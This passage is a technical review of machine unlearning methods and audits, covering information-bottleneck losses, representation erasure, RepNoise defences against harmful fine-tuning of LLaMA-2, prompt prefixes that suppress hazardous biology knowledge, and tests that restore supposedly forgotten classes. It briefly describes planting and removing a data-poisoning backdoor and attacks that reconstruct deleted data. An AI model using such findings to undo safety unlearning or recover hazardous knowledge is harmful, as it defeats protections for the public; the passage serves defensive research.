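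Neither term includes the forget set. The forgetting comes from the update rule, which uses an *influence function*, −H⁻¹∇L, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss on one example and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The product estimates the direction in which the weights would have moved if that example had counted slightly more in training. Subtracting it for each example in the deletion request approximates training without that data. The bottleneck adds a penalty on each update.

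Han and colleagues want to remove patterns that many examples share. In one experiment, each digit in the training set had its own background colour, so a network could recognise a digit by its colour alone. They tried to make the network forget the colours. On a test set that paired colours and digits at random, the correlation between colour and prediction fell as unlearning proceeded.

On handwritten digits, adding the bottleneck to the influence function raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 92.59 to 94.37 per cent in the pattern-removal task. Retraining reached 97.85 per cent but took 18.42 minutes instead of 1.27. The bottleneck also lowered the membership inference score, a measure of privacy, from 6.27 to 4.33 per cent, which Han and colleagues count as an improvement. But unlearning is usually judged by closeness to the retrained model, which scored 21.25 per cent, so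 by that standard the bottleneck made the result worse. When they removed random examples instead, the bottleneck raised the score from 5.04 to 10.14 per cent, closer to the retrained model's 13.67.

### Compressing the representation of the forget set

An attacker who can query a model before and after a deletion can learn about the deleted data by comparing its outputs. The attacker trains a similar model on other data, simulates deletions, and trains a second network to reconstruct the deleted images from the changes in output. *CRFU* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compresses the representation to try to prevent this.

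Their method requires a network that was trained with an information bottleneck from the start. Its encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution for each photograph and draws z from it, as in the variational bottleneck of Alemi and colleagues. CRFU then continues training on the forget set alone, using a frozen copy of the original model, p₀, for reference. For a photograph x with label y, the loss is

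β · [ β_u · D( p(z|x) ‖ q(z) ) + D( p₀(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) ) ] + β_u · ln p(y|z) + D( p₀(ŷ|z) ‖ p(ŷ|z) )

The first divergence pulls the representation towards a standard Gaussian q, which is the same for every photograph. Its average is an upper bound on I(Z;X_f), and the bound applies to the actual network because the encoder is random. The second divergence keeps the representation near its original position. The last two terms play the same two roles for the prediction ŷ. The term ln p(y|z) falls as the head becomes less confident in the correct label, and the final divergence limits changes in the prediction.

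The label term is much weaker than the bound on the photographs. By Barber and Agakov's result, the head's average log-probability for the correct label, plus the entropy of the labels, is a lower bound on I(Z;Y_f), where Y_f is the forgotten label. Lowering this bound does not limit the information, so it stops this head from predicting the label, but a new head might still predict it from z.

This weak term probably causes most of the forgetting. In the main tests of unlearning on handwritten digits, β was 0.001 and β_u was 0.1, so the label term had a weight of 0.1 and the pull towards q had a weight of 0.0001. The two representation terms also oppose each other on the same photographs. If all variances are fixed at 1, they balance when each representation has moved 9 per cent of the way to zero.

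To test the defence, Wang, Zhang and colleagues deleted nine images and let the attacker see the representations, which reveal at least as much as the outputs. The table compares no compression with the strongest compression. Higher reconstruction error means better protection, and an attack AUC of 0.5 means the attacker does no better than guessing.

| | Reconstruction error | Membership attack AUC | Accuracy |
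|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, β = 0 | 231 | 0.674 | 97.45% |
| Handwritten digits, β = 1 | 668 | 0.515 | 95.75% |
| CIFAR-10, β = 0 | 1,174 | 0.821 | 84.75% |
| CIFAR-10, β = 1 | 1,550 | 0.571 | 82.95% |

This greatly improves privacy and lowers accuracy by about two points. But β had the same value in the original training and in unlearning, so the bottleneck in the original training may provide most of the protection. Running an ordinary unlearning method on the same compressed network would show whether it does. The attacker can still infer the deleted labels, as the paper acknowledges.

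Wang, Zhang and colleagues state that minimising their loss is equivalent to retraining with a bottleneck on the retain set. Their proof shows only that the sum of the original and unlearning losses is an upper bound on the retraining loss, and this sum can have a different minimum from the retraining loss. In a test on CIFAR-10, they planted a backdoor in 6 per cent of the training data and then used their method, CRFU, to remove it. CRFU took 0.72 seconds and cut the backdoor's success rate to 1.7 per cent, but test accuracy was 75.17 per cent, compared with 86.65 per cent after retraining.

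A company whose network has no bottleneck would have to train a new network before using CRFU, and could simply leave the forget set out of that training. The attack is still relevant to Representation Unlearning. After class forgetting, the added layer changes the scores for photographs of ships far more than those for other photographs, so anyone who kept the old scores could tell which class the company had deleted.

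### Changing the encoder to match other data

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Label-Agnostic Forgetting*, model how features are distributed instead of pulling them to a fixed point. They train two variational autoencoders to reconstruct features, one on the whole training set, which stands in for the retain set, and the other on the forget set. They then adjust the model's encoder so that the first autoencoder reconstructs retained features well and the second reconstructs forgotten features badly. A further loss keeps retained features pointing in their original directions so that the old head still works.

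The method needs no labels, but it does need photographs from both sets. The autoencoder's training loss is a variational bound because it includes a KL term, but Shen and colleagues drop that term during unlearning to give the encoder more freedom. The unlearning loss therefore doesn't bound the information in the features. Forgotten features can become hard for one particular autoencoder to reconstruct while remaining easy to tell apart.

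On CIFAR-10, the method reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 2.15 per cent, with 82.38 per cent on the other classes. A retrained model scored 0 and 87.01 per cent. Brief training on some labelled photographs from the retained classes brought the method's figures close to those, at 0.15 and 87.15 per cent. In a clothing dataset, the forgotten T-shirts ended up mostly among the shirts, as they did in the retrained model. This is a better outcome than gathering them all at the overall mean.

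Shen and colleagues also removed 40 per cent of the examples in five of the classes, chosen at random, with and without the forgetting loss. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the retained photographs was 78.13 per cent without the loss and 78.03 per cent with it, and the success rate of a membership attack was 56.98 per cent without it and 57.65 per cent with it. They attribute the small effect to the similarity between the forgotten and retained features. This similarity also makes random forgetting difficult for the added layer, and here it limited a method that could change the whole encoder. *Adversarial Mixup Unlearning* (2025), a later method that also works without labels, instead uses a generator to produce blended examples meant to stop unlearning from damaging the rest of the model.

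*Selective Unlearning via Representation Erasure Using Domain Adversarial Training* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents SURE, a method that compares the forget set with photographs of the same kind that the model has never seen. This comparison suits random forgetting better. A small classifier predicts from z which of the two sets a photograph came from. Training improves the classifier, but the gradient changes sign before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder learns to make the two sets harder to tell apart. Meanwhile, the encoder and head continue training on the labelled retain set.

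Let M be the set from which a photograph came, with both sets equally likely. If the classifier's average loss is ℓ bits, then I(M;Z) is at least 1 − ℓ. A classifier that is right 80 per cent of the time, and always 80 per cent confident, has a loss of 0.722 bits, so the features hold at least 0.278 bits about membership. Once the classifier can only guess, the bound is zero. The classifier keeps retraining as the encoder changes, so the encoder cannot lower the bound merely by making one fixed classifier fail. But this too is only a lower bound, and a different type of classifier might still tell the two sets apart.

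SURE's target, unlike I(Z′;X_f) = 0, is consistent with how a retrained model behaves. A retrained model was trained on neither set, so if both contain the same kind of photographs, its features carry no information about M, although they still distinguish a tanker from a dinghy. Matching the two sets isn't sufficient for class forgetting, because a network that generalises perfectly may treat old and new ships alike and still recognise them all. The continued training on other classes has to stop it from predicting "ship".

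In the main comparison, SURE's accuracy was within 1.0 point of the retrained model's on the forget set and within 0.34 on test photographs. The closest competitor, which fine-tunes with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, had gaps of 3.0 and 0.62. These figures come from the best epoch of each run. Averaged over the five best epochs, SURE's gaps were 2.52 and 0.66.

Sepahvand and colleagues also attacked the features, using the nearest neighbours of each feature vector to guess membership. When ten photographs were removed from one class, SURE came closest to the retrained model under this attack. For random forgetting, their standard membership attacks on the outputs barely worked against any model, including the retrained one, so those tests provide little evidence about privacy. SURE also needed more updates for random forgetting. They suggest training a separate classifier for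 each class, which would require more computation and storage.

*Erase at the Core* extends feature-based unlearning to four stages of a ResNet-50. Small extra modules turn each stage's output into unit-length feature vectors. At every stage, one loss increases the inner products between forgotten and retained vectors, and another trains a classifier on the retain set. Later stages get more weight in the total loss.

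The first loss raises the average inner product over all pairs of forgotten and retained features, which equals the inner product of the two sets' mean vectors. For vectors of length 1, this is equivalent to reducing the average squared distance between the pairs. At each depth, the loss is therefore the forgetting loss of Representation Unlearning with a reference batch taken only from the retain set. It too pulls forgotten features towards a mean, although the paper describes it as spreading them among the retained ones.

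The table shows the effect of forgetting 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet. Similarity is the centred kernel alignment with the original model's features on the forgotten classes, multiplied by 100. Both unlearning methods had zero accuracy on those classes.

| | Test accuracy, retained classes | Similarity to original features |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.47% | 100 |
| Retrained model | 77.62% | 86.19 |
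| Contrastive loss at the last stage only | 75.49% | 69.52 |
| Erase at the Core | 73.84% | 38.68 |

The paper counts lower similarity to the original model's features as better, but the retrained model's features stay much closer to the original's than those of the model trained at four depths. Judged against retraining, training at four depths therefore changes the features too much, although its result is close to retraining on the Information Difference Index, another measure of what remains inside a network. The paper leaves formal guarantees to future work.

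### Language models

Almudévar and Ortega propose extending their method to language models but have not tested it on them. A language model produces a feature vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer, rather than one for each example. Its output head has a weight vector for each token in the vocabulary, so no row of W can serve as a prototype for a topic such as virology. A text about virology also consists mostly of ordinary words, whose features lie among those of retained text, much as the features of cat images to be forgotten lie among those of retained cat images.

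*RepSelect*, presented at ICML in 2026, attributes the weakness of existing methods to this overlap. Those methods change representations that both kinds of text share, so they damage general abilities, and brief further training restores the forgotten knowledge. *RepSelect* removes the main directions of variation from the activations and gradients before each update, leaving what is specific to the forget set.

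*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-based Preference Optimization* (2026) adapts SURE's adversarial approach. It pairs a toxic and a harmless continuation of the same prompt and applies the erasure to each token. The pairs let the method compare toxic and harmless text that starts the same way, which it could not do by pulling representations towards one overall mean.

In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) consider an attacker who has a model's weights and fine-tunes it on harmful text. They model the probability that this training produces a harmful model as depending on the difference in loss between the starting and harmful models and on the size of the gradients along the way. According to their theorem, this probability is lowest when the starting weights minimise I(X;Z), the mutual information between harmful text X and the model's internal activations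 Z.

The resulting loss, RepNoise, has three parts. One preserves performance on harmless text, another raises the error on harmful text, and the third pushes the activations for harmful text towards Gaussian noise at every layer. In theory, the third part is the average divergence of p(z|x) from a fixed Gaussian r, the same upper bound as in CRFU. Like the earlier bounds, it exceeds the information, here I(Z;X), by D( p(z) ‖ r ).

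In practice, Rosati and colleagues replace the divergence with maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how much two sets of samples differ. Minimizing this difference between activations and noise samples reduces something like that excess, which is not information about X. The activations for many harmful texts could together look exactly like Gaussian noise while each text still had distinct activations. The derivation therefore does not show that the trained loss removes information.

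The experiments are more encouraging. Rosati and colleagues attacked LLaMA-2-7B-chat with 10,000 harmful examples and scored its answers with a harmfulness classifier. At the lowest of three learning rates, the attack raised the undefended model's score from 0.05 to 0.74. A model defended with only the first two parts of the loss reached 0.70, and one defended with all three reached 0.12. A linear probe for harmful inputs was also less accurate on the defended model, and the attack did not restore the probe's accuracy. The defense lowered the score on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, only from 0.46 to 0.45.

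They then repeated the defence with some of the 32 layers frozen. The table gives harmfulness after attacks at that same learning rate.

| Layers frozen during the defence | 1,000 harmful examples | 10,000 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 20 to 31 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Last layer only | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| 10 to 20 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

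The defence failed completely when the earliest layers were frozen. The result for the last layer is odd, since freezing it along with eleven others did no harm, so the individual figures may be noisy. The importance of early layers still counts against adding a layer at the end of a frozen network as a defence. An attacker with the weights could fine-tune everything before the added layer, or delete it.

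RepNoise held up against types of harm that Rosati and colleagues had left out of the defence, but only when the examples came from the same dataset. Harmful questions from another dataset, higher learning rates and more data could each break it. It also needs paired safe and unsafe examples.

Many companies use a language model through another company's service and cannot change its weights. *CAP* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model frozen and trains a much smaller one, with 0.6 billion parameters, to write a short prefix for each question. Text consists of discrete tokens, so gradients cannot pass from the large model's answer back to the prefix. *CAP* therefore uses reinforcement learning, which needs only a numerical reward.

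For a question q with reference answer a, let a_f be the model's response after a forgetting prefix and a_r its response after a retaining prefix. The information part of the reward comes from minimising

I(a_f;a|q) − β · I(a_r;a|q)

The upper bound on the first term is again a KL divergence with a chosen distribution. The lower bound on the second is InfoNCE, which scores how well a response matches its own reference answer compared with the reference answers to other questions in the batch.

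If each question has only one reference answer, knowing q means knowing a, and both terms are zero whatever the prefixes do. The retention condition in Representation Unlearning has the same problem. InfoNCE still gives useful feedback because it compares answers across questions, so it measures the information without conditioning on q. The reward also includes a direct check of whether the answer is right and a term that favors prefixes of a certain length. In an ablation on Zephyr-7B, an open model, forgetting and retention were less well balanced without the information part of the reward.

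The prefixes transferred to models that were not used to train them. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, which the models should forget, and on MMLU. Random guessing would give 25 per cent on both.

| | Biology before | Biology after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% | 24.8% | 54.1% | 51.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.8% | 35.9% | 84.7% | 80.6% |
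| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.6% | 30.3% | 84.5% | 82.4% |

Removing the prefix generator brings all the knowledge back. Wang, Guo and colleagues present this as an advantage, but it means that CAP controls access to the knowledge and deletes none of it. The same is true of an added layer that a company can switch off. CAP shows that a small external component can selectively change a frozen language model's behaviour. It has an advantage over the added layer because it generates both forgetting and retaining prefixes, and the large model selects between them after processing the whole question, whereas the added layer applies one function to every feature vector.

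The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What training changes | Information in the objective | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation Unlearning | An added layer | Upper bound, between new features and forgotten photographs | Both sets, or the forget set and class counts |
| *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* | The weights, by adding noise | Upper bound, between weights and forget set | Retain set |
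| Unlearning Information Bottleneck | The weights | Between weights and retained data | Forgotten patterns and training data |
| CRFU | Encoder and head | Upper bound for photographs, lower bound for labels | Labelled forget set and a model trained with a bottleneck |
| Label-Agnostic Forgetting | Encoder | No bound after dropping the KL terms | Both sets, unlabelled |
| SURE | Encoder and head | Lower bound, between features and membership | Labelled retain set, forget set and unseen photographs |
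| Erase at the Core | Encoder, head and temporary modules | None, only similarity of features | Both sets, labelled |
| RepNoise | The language model's weights | Upper bound in theory, between activations and harmful text | Paired harmful and harmless text |
| CAP | A separate prompt writer | Between responses and reference answers | Questions and answers of both kinds |

A company that keeps its weights private could still try adding a layer just before a language model's output head. In LLaMA-2-7B, that head turns 4,096 features into scores for 32,000 tokens. A linear f would fold into the head as before, but it could no longer reproduce every possible head, because f has about 17 million parameters and the head has 131 million.

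Choosing where f should send the features is harder. Moving every token of a forgotten text to the overall mean would give each position the same scores, so the model would probably repeat one common word. A retrained model would write fluent sentences without the forgotten facts. So the added layer would need a different target for each token, for example the features the same model produces when it declines to answer.

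## What stays inside the network

Almudévar and Ortega acknowledge that their method protects only the output. The encoder does not change, so its features Z still hold whatever information they held about the forget set. Someone with access to Z may be able to recover that information, so whether this limitation is acceptable depends on who has access.

### Hosted models, released models and deletion requests

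Suppose a company runs an image classifier on its own servers and returns only class scores. Customers never see z, and after class forgetting, the scores for ships come from z′. For these customers, the method works about as well as the accuracy figures suggest. It works less well if the company sells the feature vectors z′, because a customer can train a new head on them. If f is linear and invertible, z′ keeps all the information that such a head could use. The company's own staff, and anyone who steals the weights, can read z directly.

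A released model has almost no protection. If the company publishes f as a separate layer, a user can remove it and recover the original classifier without any data or training. Folding a linear f into the head prevents this, because the original head is then gone. But the encoder is still there, so a user with some labelled photographs of ships can train a new head.

A person who asks a company to delete their photographs may care less about what customers see than about what the company keeps, which includes an encoder that learned from those photographs. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, argue that laws such as the GDPR require removal from the internal representations too, though this is legally unsettled. Deletion requests also tend to concern a few examples rather than a whole class, and in random forgetting f hardly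 changed even the outputs.

Almudévar and Ortega suggest, as future work, training the whole encoder with the same two losses, which they expect would also erase the information from the weights. This would take much more computation, partly because the company could no longer compute the features once and reuse them. The losses compare only the final features, so nothing forces the earlier layers to lose the information. In random forgetting, the encoder could move 500 particular cats away from 4,500 others only by learning to recognise those 500, which would leave a new trace of the data it was supposed to forget.

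### Passing the output tests with a new head

*An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning* (Jeon, Jeung and colleagues, 2026) introduces a deliberately superficial unlearning method to see whether the usual tests would detect it. The method, *head distillation*, freezes the encoder and trains only the head to match the original model's prediction with the score for the forgotten class set to minus infinity. The head therefore learns to answer as the original model would if a forgotten class such as "ship" were not an option.

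"Unlearning in Representation Space with an Information Bottleneck" compares its method with five others for removing one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18. All six methods reduced accuracy on the forgotten photographs to zero.

| | Head distillation | The five other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 6.2 seconds | 177 to 386 seconds |
| Gap to retrained model, test accuracy | 0.42 points | 0.02 to 2.54 points |
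| Gap to retrained model, membership attack | 8.59 points | 9.08 to 14.73 points |
| Divergence from retrained model's outputs | 0.519 | 0.469 to 0.788 |

Head distillation ranked first on the membership attack and second on the divergence, although it left the encoder's features unchanged. In a longer list of twelve competitors, only three came closer to the retrained model under the attack. In random forgetting, head distillation's gap of 2.35 points was the second smallest of eleven.

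For class forgetting, even the 6.2 seconds are unnecessary. Deleting the forgotten class's row from the head produces the target predictions exactly.

In the linear version of Representation Unlearning, the linear f followed by the original head is just a new head on the original features, so the method's good results on the output tests are no evidence that it removed anything from the network. Head distillation arguably has the better target, since it assigns each ship image to the class it most resembles, whereas the forgetting term pulls all ship images towards the overall mean. Neither team compared the two methods.

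### The Information Difference Index

Jeon and colleagues propose measuring how much information each layer of the encoder holds about whether a photograph is in the forget set. Let Y be 1 for photographs in the forget set and 0 for those in the retain set. The information that layer ℓ's representation, Z_ℓ, holds about Y is I(Z_ℓ;Y). If the forget set is one class in ten, Y has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so no layer can hold more than that about Y.

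To estimate how much information a layer holds about Y, "Unlearning in Representation Space with an Information Bottleneck" freezes the network up to that layer, resets the later layers to random weights and trains them to predict Y. A final linear step turns each photograph into a short vector, and two more trained vectors represent Y = 0 and Y = 1. Training increases the inner product between a photograph's vector and the vector for its own label, relative to its inner products with the label vectors of other photographs in the batch. The resulting score is InfoNCE, the lower bound that CAP also uses, so a layer may hold more information than the estimate.

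The *Information Difference Index* (IDI) adds up the estimates over the layers and places the unlearned model on a scale between the retrained and original models:

IDI = Σ [ I(unlearned) − I(retrained) ] / Σ [ I(original) − I(retrained) ]

For example, suppose two layers hold 0.44 and 0.42 bits in the original model, 0.42 and 0.34 in the retrained one, and 0.43 and 0.36 in the unlearned one. The numerator is 0.01 + 0.02 and the denominator is 0.02 + 0.08, so the index is 0.3. Jeon and colleagues use only the later blocks of the network, because the original and retrained models hardly differ in the early ones.

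The table gives results for removing one class from CIFAR-10 and five from ImageNet. Random-label unlearning trains the network on the photographs to be forgotten with random labels. SalUn does the same but updates only the weights that matter most for those photographs.

| | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0 | 0 |
| COLA | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| SCRUB | −0.056 | 0.517 |
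| Fine-tuning | 0.671 | 0.102 |
| Random labels | 0.830 | 1.002 |
| SalUn | 0.936 | 0.343 |
| Head distillation | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Bad Teacher | 1.014 | 1.152 |

On CIFAR-10, all these models misclassify at least 99.9 per cent of the forgotten photographs, so they can't be distinguished by accuracy. Their index scores do differ, but a method's score on one dataset doesn't reliably predict its score on another. SCRUB matches retraining on CIFAR-10 but leaves about half of the excess information on ImageNet, while fine-tuning does much better on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

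An unchanged encoder scores exactly 1, because the numerator and denominator are then the same sum. Representation Unlearning leaves the encoder unchanged, so it must also score 1, whatever f does. Counting Z′ as an extra layer would not improve the score if f is linear and invertible.

Training the whole encoder with the paper's losses might not lower the index either. If every ship ended up at the overall mean μ, away from most retained photographs, I(Z;Y) would be close to its maximum. Bad Teacher may score above 1 for a similar reason, since a network has to recognise ships to imitate an incompetent teacher only on them.

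Jeon and colleagues also propose COLA (collapse and align), which avoids this by training on the retain set only. In the collapse phase, a contrastive loss pulls retained photographs of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. As the retained clusters shrink, the features of forgotten photographs fall into them. The alignment phase then trains the whole network on the retained labels so that the head fits the new features. On CIFAR-10, COLA's test accuracy was 95.36 per cent, compared with 95.64 per cent for retraining.

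COLA's running times give a rough idea of how long it takes to change the encoder. COLA took 4.9 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 171 minutes on ImageNet, while head distillation took 0.1 and 4.75 minutes. Retraining took 155 minutes on CIFAR-10 and about 44 hours on ImageNet, so a whole-encoder method can still save a lot of time over retraining.

The index has some weaknesses. It needs a retrained model, although Jeon and colleagues suggest using another unlearned model as the reference when none is available. A surplus in one layer can cancel a deficit in another, so the score can be zero even when individual layers don't match. In class forgetting, Y records only whether a photograph shows a ship, so the index measures how well the network recognises ships, not whether it memorised particular photographs of them.

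### What a new linear head can read

A simpler test of the features is a *linear probe*, a new linear head trained on the frozen features with labels for every class, including the forgotten one. Gao and colleagues trained such probes after removing one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18. The table gives accuracy on that class.

| | Model's own output | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 93.98% | 94.02% |
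| Random labels | 0% | 92.49% |
| SalUn | 0% | 92.57% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 74.79% |
| Retrained model | 0% | 77.35% |

After random-label unlearning, the model never recognises the forgotten class, but a new head can recognise it nearly as well as the original model did. Gao and colleagues found that the forgotten photographs still clustered around their class mean, but the weight vector for that class in the model's own head no longer pointed towards that mean.

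With Representation Unlearning, a probe on z would perform as well as it does in the original model. A probe on z′ should also perform as well if f is linear and invertible and the probe trains for long enough.

The retrained model's 77.35 per cent is more surprising, since that model was never trained on the class. Gao and colleagues attribute it to learned features transferring between classes. A network that has learned to detect wings, wheels and water from other classes can represent a ship fairly well without having been trained on one.

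Jeon and colleagues ran a similar test on the same dataset and type of network, but a new head on the retrained model reached at most 41 per cent. They trained the heads on a random 2 per cent of the training data (1,000 photographs, or about 100 per class), whereas Gao and colleagues used the full dataset. A head trained on 100 photographs of ships will naturally recognise fewer ships than one trained on 5,000.

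The amount of data is probably not the whole explanation. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, also used the full dataset, but they trained their probe for only ten passes at a low learning rate and got 45.14 per cent for the retrained model. The retrained networks also differed between the three studies.

The results are compatible because a retrained network's features contain much of the information needed to recognise the missing class, but a new head needs many examples and enough training to extract it. The same information is easy to extract from the original model. The gap between the two models was 53 points in the short test by Yong and colleagues and 17 points in the test by Gao and colleagues. A probe result therefore means little unless a retrained model has been probed in the same way.

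### Whether zero information is the right target

By these measurements, retraining leaves much of the information about a forgotten class in the network. When Gao and colleagues removed one class from CIFAR-100, the probe recognised it 85.20 per cent of the time in the retrained model, compared with 75.00 per cent in the original. When they removed 20 classes from Tiny ImageNet, the figure was lower in the retrained model, at 30.36 per cent compared with 66.08 per cent.

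The condition I(Z′;X_f) = 0 is stricter still. Even a network that never trained on ships can represent a tanker differently from a dinghy, so zero is the wrong target if the aim is to behave as though the network had never trained on the data.

Jeon and colleagues use the term *over-unlearning* for removing more information than retraining does, which gives a negative index. One of their baselines, EU-10, scored −0.349 on CIFAR-10, and its test accuracy was 2 points below the retrained model's. An untrained network with random weights scored −1.281. Since ruining a network can produce a very low score, the score is informative only alongside accuracy on the retained classes.

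Gao and colleagues, by contrast, count it as an improvement when a probe is less accurate on the forgotten class than it is in the retrained model. They replace each of the head's weight vectors with the mean features of its class. Unlearning then has to change the features, because it can no longer suppress a class by changing the head's weights alone. Combined with UNSIR, this cut the probe's accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class to 31.16 per cent. The model itself still correctly classified 12.91 per cent of that class, and its accuracy on the retained classes was 91.79 per cent, about 3 points below retraining. They describe the improvement over retraining as consistent, but with random labels and SalUn the probe's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still about 85 per cent, higher than in the retrained model.

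The better target depends on the purpose. Someone removing a dangerous capability may well want to leave less information in the network than retraining would, because a retrained model that can quickly relearn the capability is still a risk. For a privacy request, going below the retrained model's level can backfire, because a network that is unusually bad at representing one class, or one person's photographs, reveals what the company deleted.

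### Audits against retrained models

Most deletion requests concern individual records, although forgetting a whole class is more convenient to test. In *RULER*, Cosma and Finke (2026) propose measures for individual records. One of them, M₂, averages the cosine similarity between each forgotten record's features in the unlearned and retrained models, then subtracts the median similarity for retained records. A negative value means that the two models' features agree less on forgotten records than on retained ones. The features are comparable because the original and retrained models start from the same random weights.

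*Unlearning in Representation Space with an Information Bottleneck* tests four unlearning methods on ten tabular datasets, with forget sets of 1, 5 and 10 per cent. All four methods pass the output tests on average, and membership attacks perform close to chance. But M₂ is negative in all 12 combinations of method and forget-set size, and significantly so in 10.

The effect is tiny, between −0.0008 and −0.0047 on a scale where identical directions score 1, and it depends on comparing a mean with a median. When Cosma and Finke used the mean for both sets, M₂ changed sign in 5 of the 12 combinations, and the number of significant results under a simpler test fell from 12 to 3. They report that independently retrained models can reach the expected value of zero, which supports their choice, but the evidence for residues in these small networks is still fragile. They found no exploitable risk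 for a classifier that returns only outputs, and they say their measures do not test legal compliance.

Their other main measure, M₄, needs no retrained model. It takes each forgotten record's similarity to its closest retained record and ranks it among the same similarities calculated for retained records. Forgotten records that blend in should have an average rank of 0.5. Cosma and Finke trained a ResNet-18 to classify faces by gender and used all photographs of certain people as the forget set. Before unlearning, the average rank was 0.94 for the smallest forget set. Gradient ascent and fine-tuning left it between 0.70 and 0.91 across the forget-set sizes. SCRUB lowered it to 0.24 for the smallest set, which they call over-displacement.

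The paper interprets the high ranks as memory of the people's identities. That may be right, but on the tabular data the retrained models deviated from 0.5 in much the same way as the unlearned ones. A high rank can therefore reflect how the data lie in feature space, and only comparison with a retrained model can distinguish the two explanations.

Yong and colleagues address the related problem that retrained models also differ from each other. They trained ten models without one CIFAR-10 class and used centred kernel alignment to measure how similar their features were. On the forgotten class, the similarity between retrained models ranged from 0.777 to 0.836. Average similarity to the retrained models was 0.580 for the original model, 0.517 for SCRUB and 0.627 for POUR-P. All seven unlearning methods fell outside the range for retrained models.

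This is the right kind of comparison, and the evaluation of Representation Unlearning lacks it. The range may be somewhat too narrow, though, because these networks started from weights trained on CIFAR-100. If they all started from the same weights, they would resemble each other more than networks trained from random weights would.

Yong and colleagues also prove that matching outputs cannot guarantee matching features. Adding a fixed vector v, where Wv = 0, to a retrained model's features for every forgotten photograph leaves the class scores unchanged, but a linear test on the features can detect the shift. With 512 features and ten classes, there are at least 502 independent directions for v.

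### Recovery tests

A residue matters more if it makes the forgotten class easier to recover. Yong and colleagues trained the unlearned and retrained models further on five forgotten photographs and counted the passes each model needed to recognise at least 90 per cent of new photographs of the class. Seven of the ten retrained models reached that level, after 44 to 48 passes. SSD, a method that dampens the weights most important to the forget set, needed 25 to 35, and POUR-D needed 15 or 16 in the two of its three runs that succeeded. Models unlearned with SCRUB took only 4 or 5 passes but lost all accuracy on the other classes, and those unlearned with the Amnesiac method never recovered the class. These results are suggestive at best because each method had only three runs.

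In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) test whether unlearning deletes a class from the intermediate layers or only suppresses it at the output. They fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on a much larger image collection, applied 12 unlearning methods, and identified internal features specific to the forgotten class. They then copied an amplified version of those features from the original model into the unlearned one and checked whether it recognised the class again. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class, with the range over the three layers they tested.

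| | After unlearning | After restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0% | 100% |
| SCRUB | 6.0% | 100% |
| SalUn | 0% | 63.3–96.3% |
| Retraining from the pretrained model | 0% | 95.7–99.6% |
| Bad Teacher | 9.5% | 0–0.6% |
| EU-K | 0% | 0% |

Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods only suppress the class. The exception was EU-K, which resets some layers and stayed at zero throughout. They attribute the result for retraining to the earlier training on the larger collection, which retraining did not undo. A company that fine-tunes a public model may therefore be unable to remove a class by repeating only the fine-tuning.

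However, the test has a serious weakness. The restored features come from the original model, so success shows that the later layers respond to them, not that the unlearned model still produces them. The retrained model's result is particularly odd because its head was never trained to connect any feature with the answer "bird". Amplifying the copied features may push the network so far outside its normal range that it outputs "bird" by default. Jang and colleagues caution that their way of finding features may not fully capture the model's behaviour, and they tested only class forgetting.

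The audits also disagree. According to the IDI, Bad Teacher keeps all the excess information, but Jang and colleagues could not restore its forgotten class. On CIFAR-10, SCRUB looks almost like a retrained model according to the IDI and the probe by Yong and colleagues, but it fails their similarity test and the restoration test. Different networks and settings may explain some of the disagreement, but no single audit is yet reliable enough to certify that a model has forgotten.

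### Separating what went from what stayed

Goel and colleagues compare a language model's features before unlearning, B, with its features after unlearning, U. Y again records whether a text belongs to the forget set. They use partial information decomposition to split the information about Y into four parts: what only B provides, what only U provides, what both provide, and what B and U provide only in combination. The part found only in B is the *unlearned knowledge*, and the part found in both is the *residual knowledge*.

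Suppose B holds 0.9 bits about membership, U holds 0.6, and 0.5 bits are common to both. In that case, unlearning removed 0.4 bits, left 0.5, and added 0.1. Comparing only the totals would suggest that it removed 0.3 bits.

Goel and colleagues estimate the shared part by training one linear classifier on B and another on U, and requiring the two to make the same predictions. The better they predict Y under that requirement, the more residual knowledge there is. The estimate is a lower bound, so a high value is a sign that knowledge remains, even if the exact amount is unknown.

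They applied this to two benchmarks. TOFU consists of profiles of 200 invented authors, and MUSE uses BBC news articles and Harry Potter material. Linear probes could still separate the forget set from other texts after every major unlearning method tested. Models with more residual knowledge were also more vulnerable to attacks that reconstruct forgotten text. Goel and colleagues propose using the features to score how risky a question is, so the model can decline to answer.

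The paper's theoretical argument needs a small correction. It cites a general form of Fano's inequality, but for a yes-or-no label, that form's lower bound on the error rate is never above zero, so it doesn't rule out any error rate. The two-outcome version does support the claim that an accurate probe implies the representation contains substantial information about the label.

A larger problem is that Y reflects subject matter as well as membership. Texts about one group of authors differ from texts about another, and a model that has read neither can probably tell them apart, just as a retrained image network can tell ships from cats. Requiring zero residual knowledge is therefore too strict. Comparing the forget set with unseen texts of the same kind, as SURE does with photographs, would come closer to measuring membership alone.

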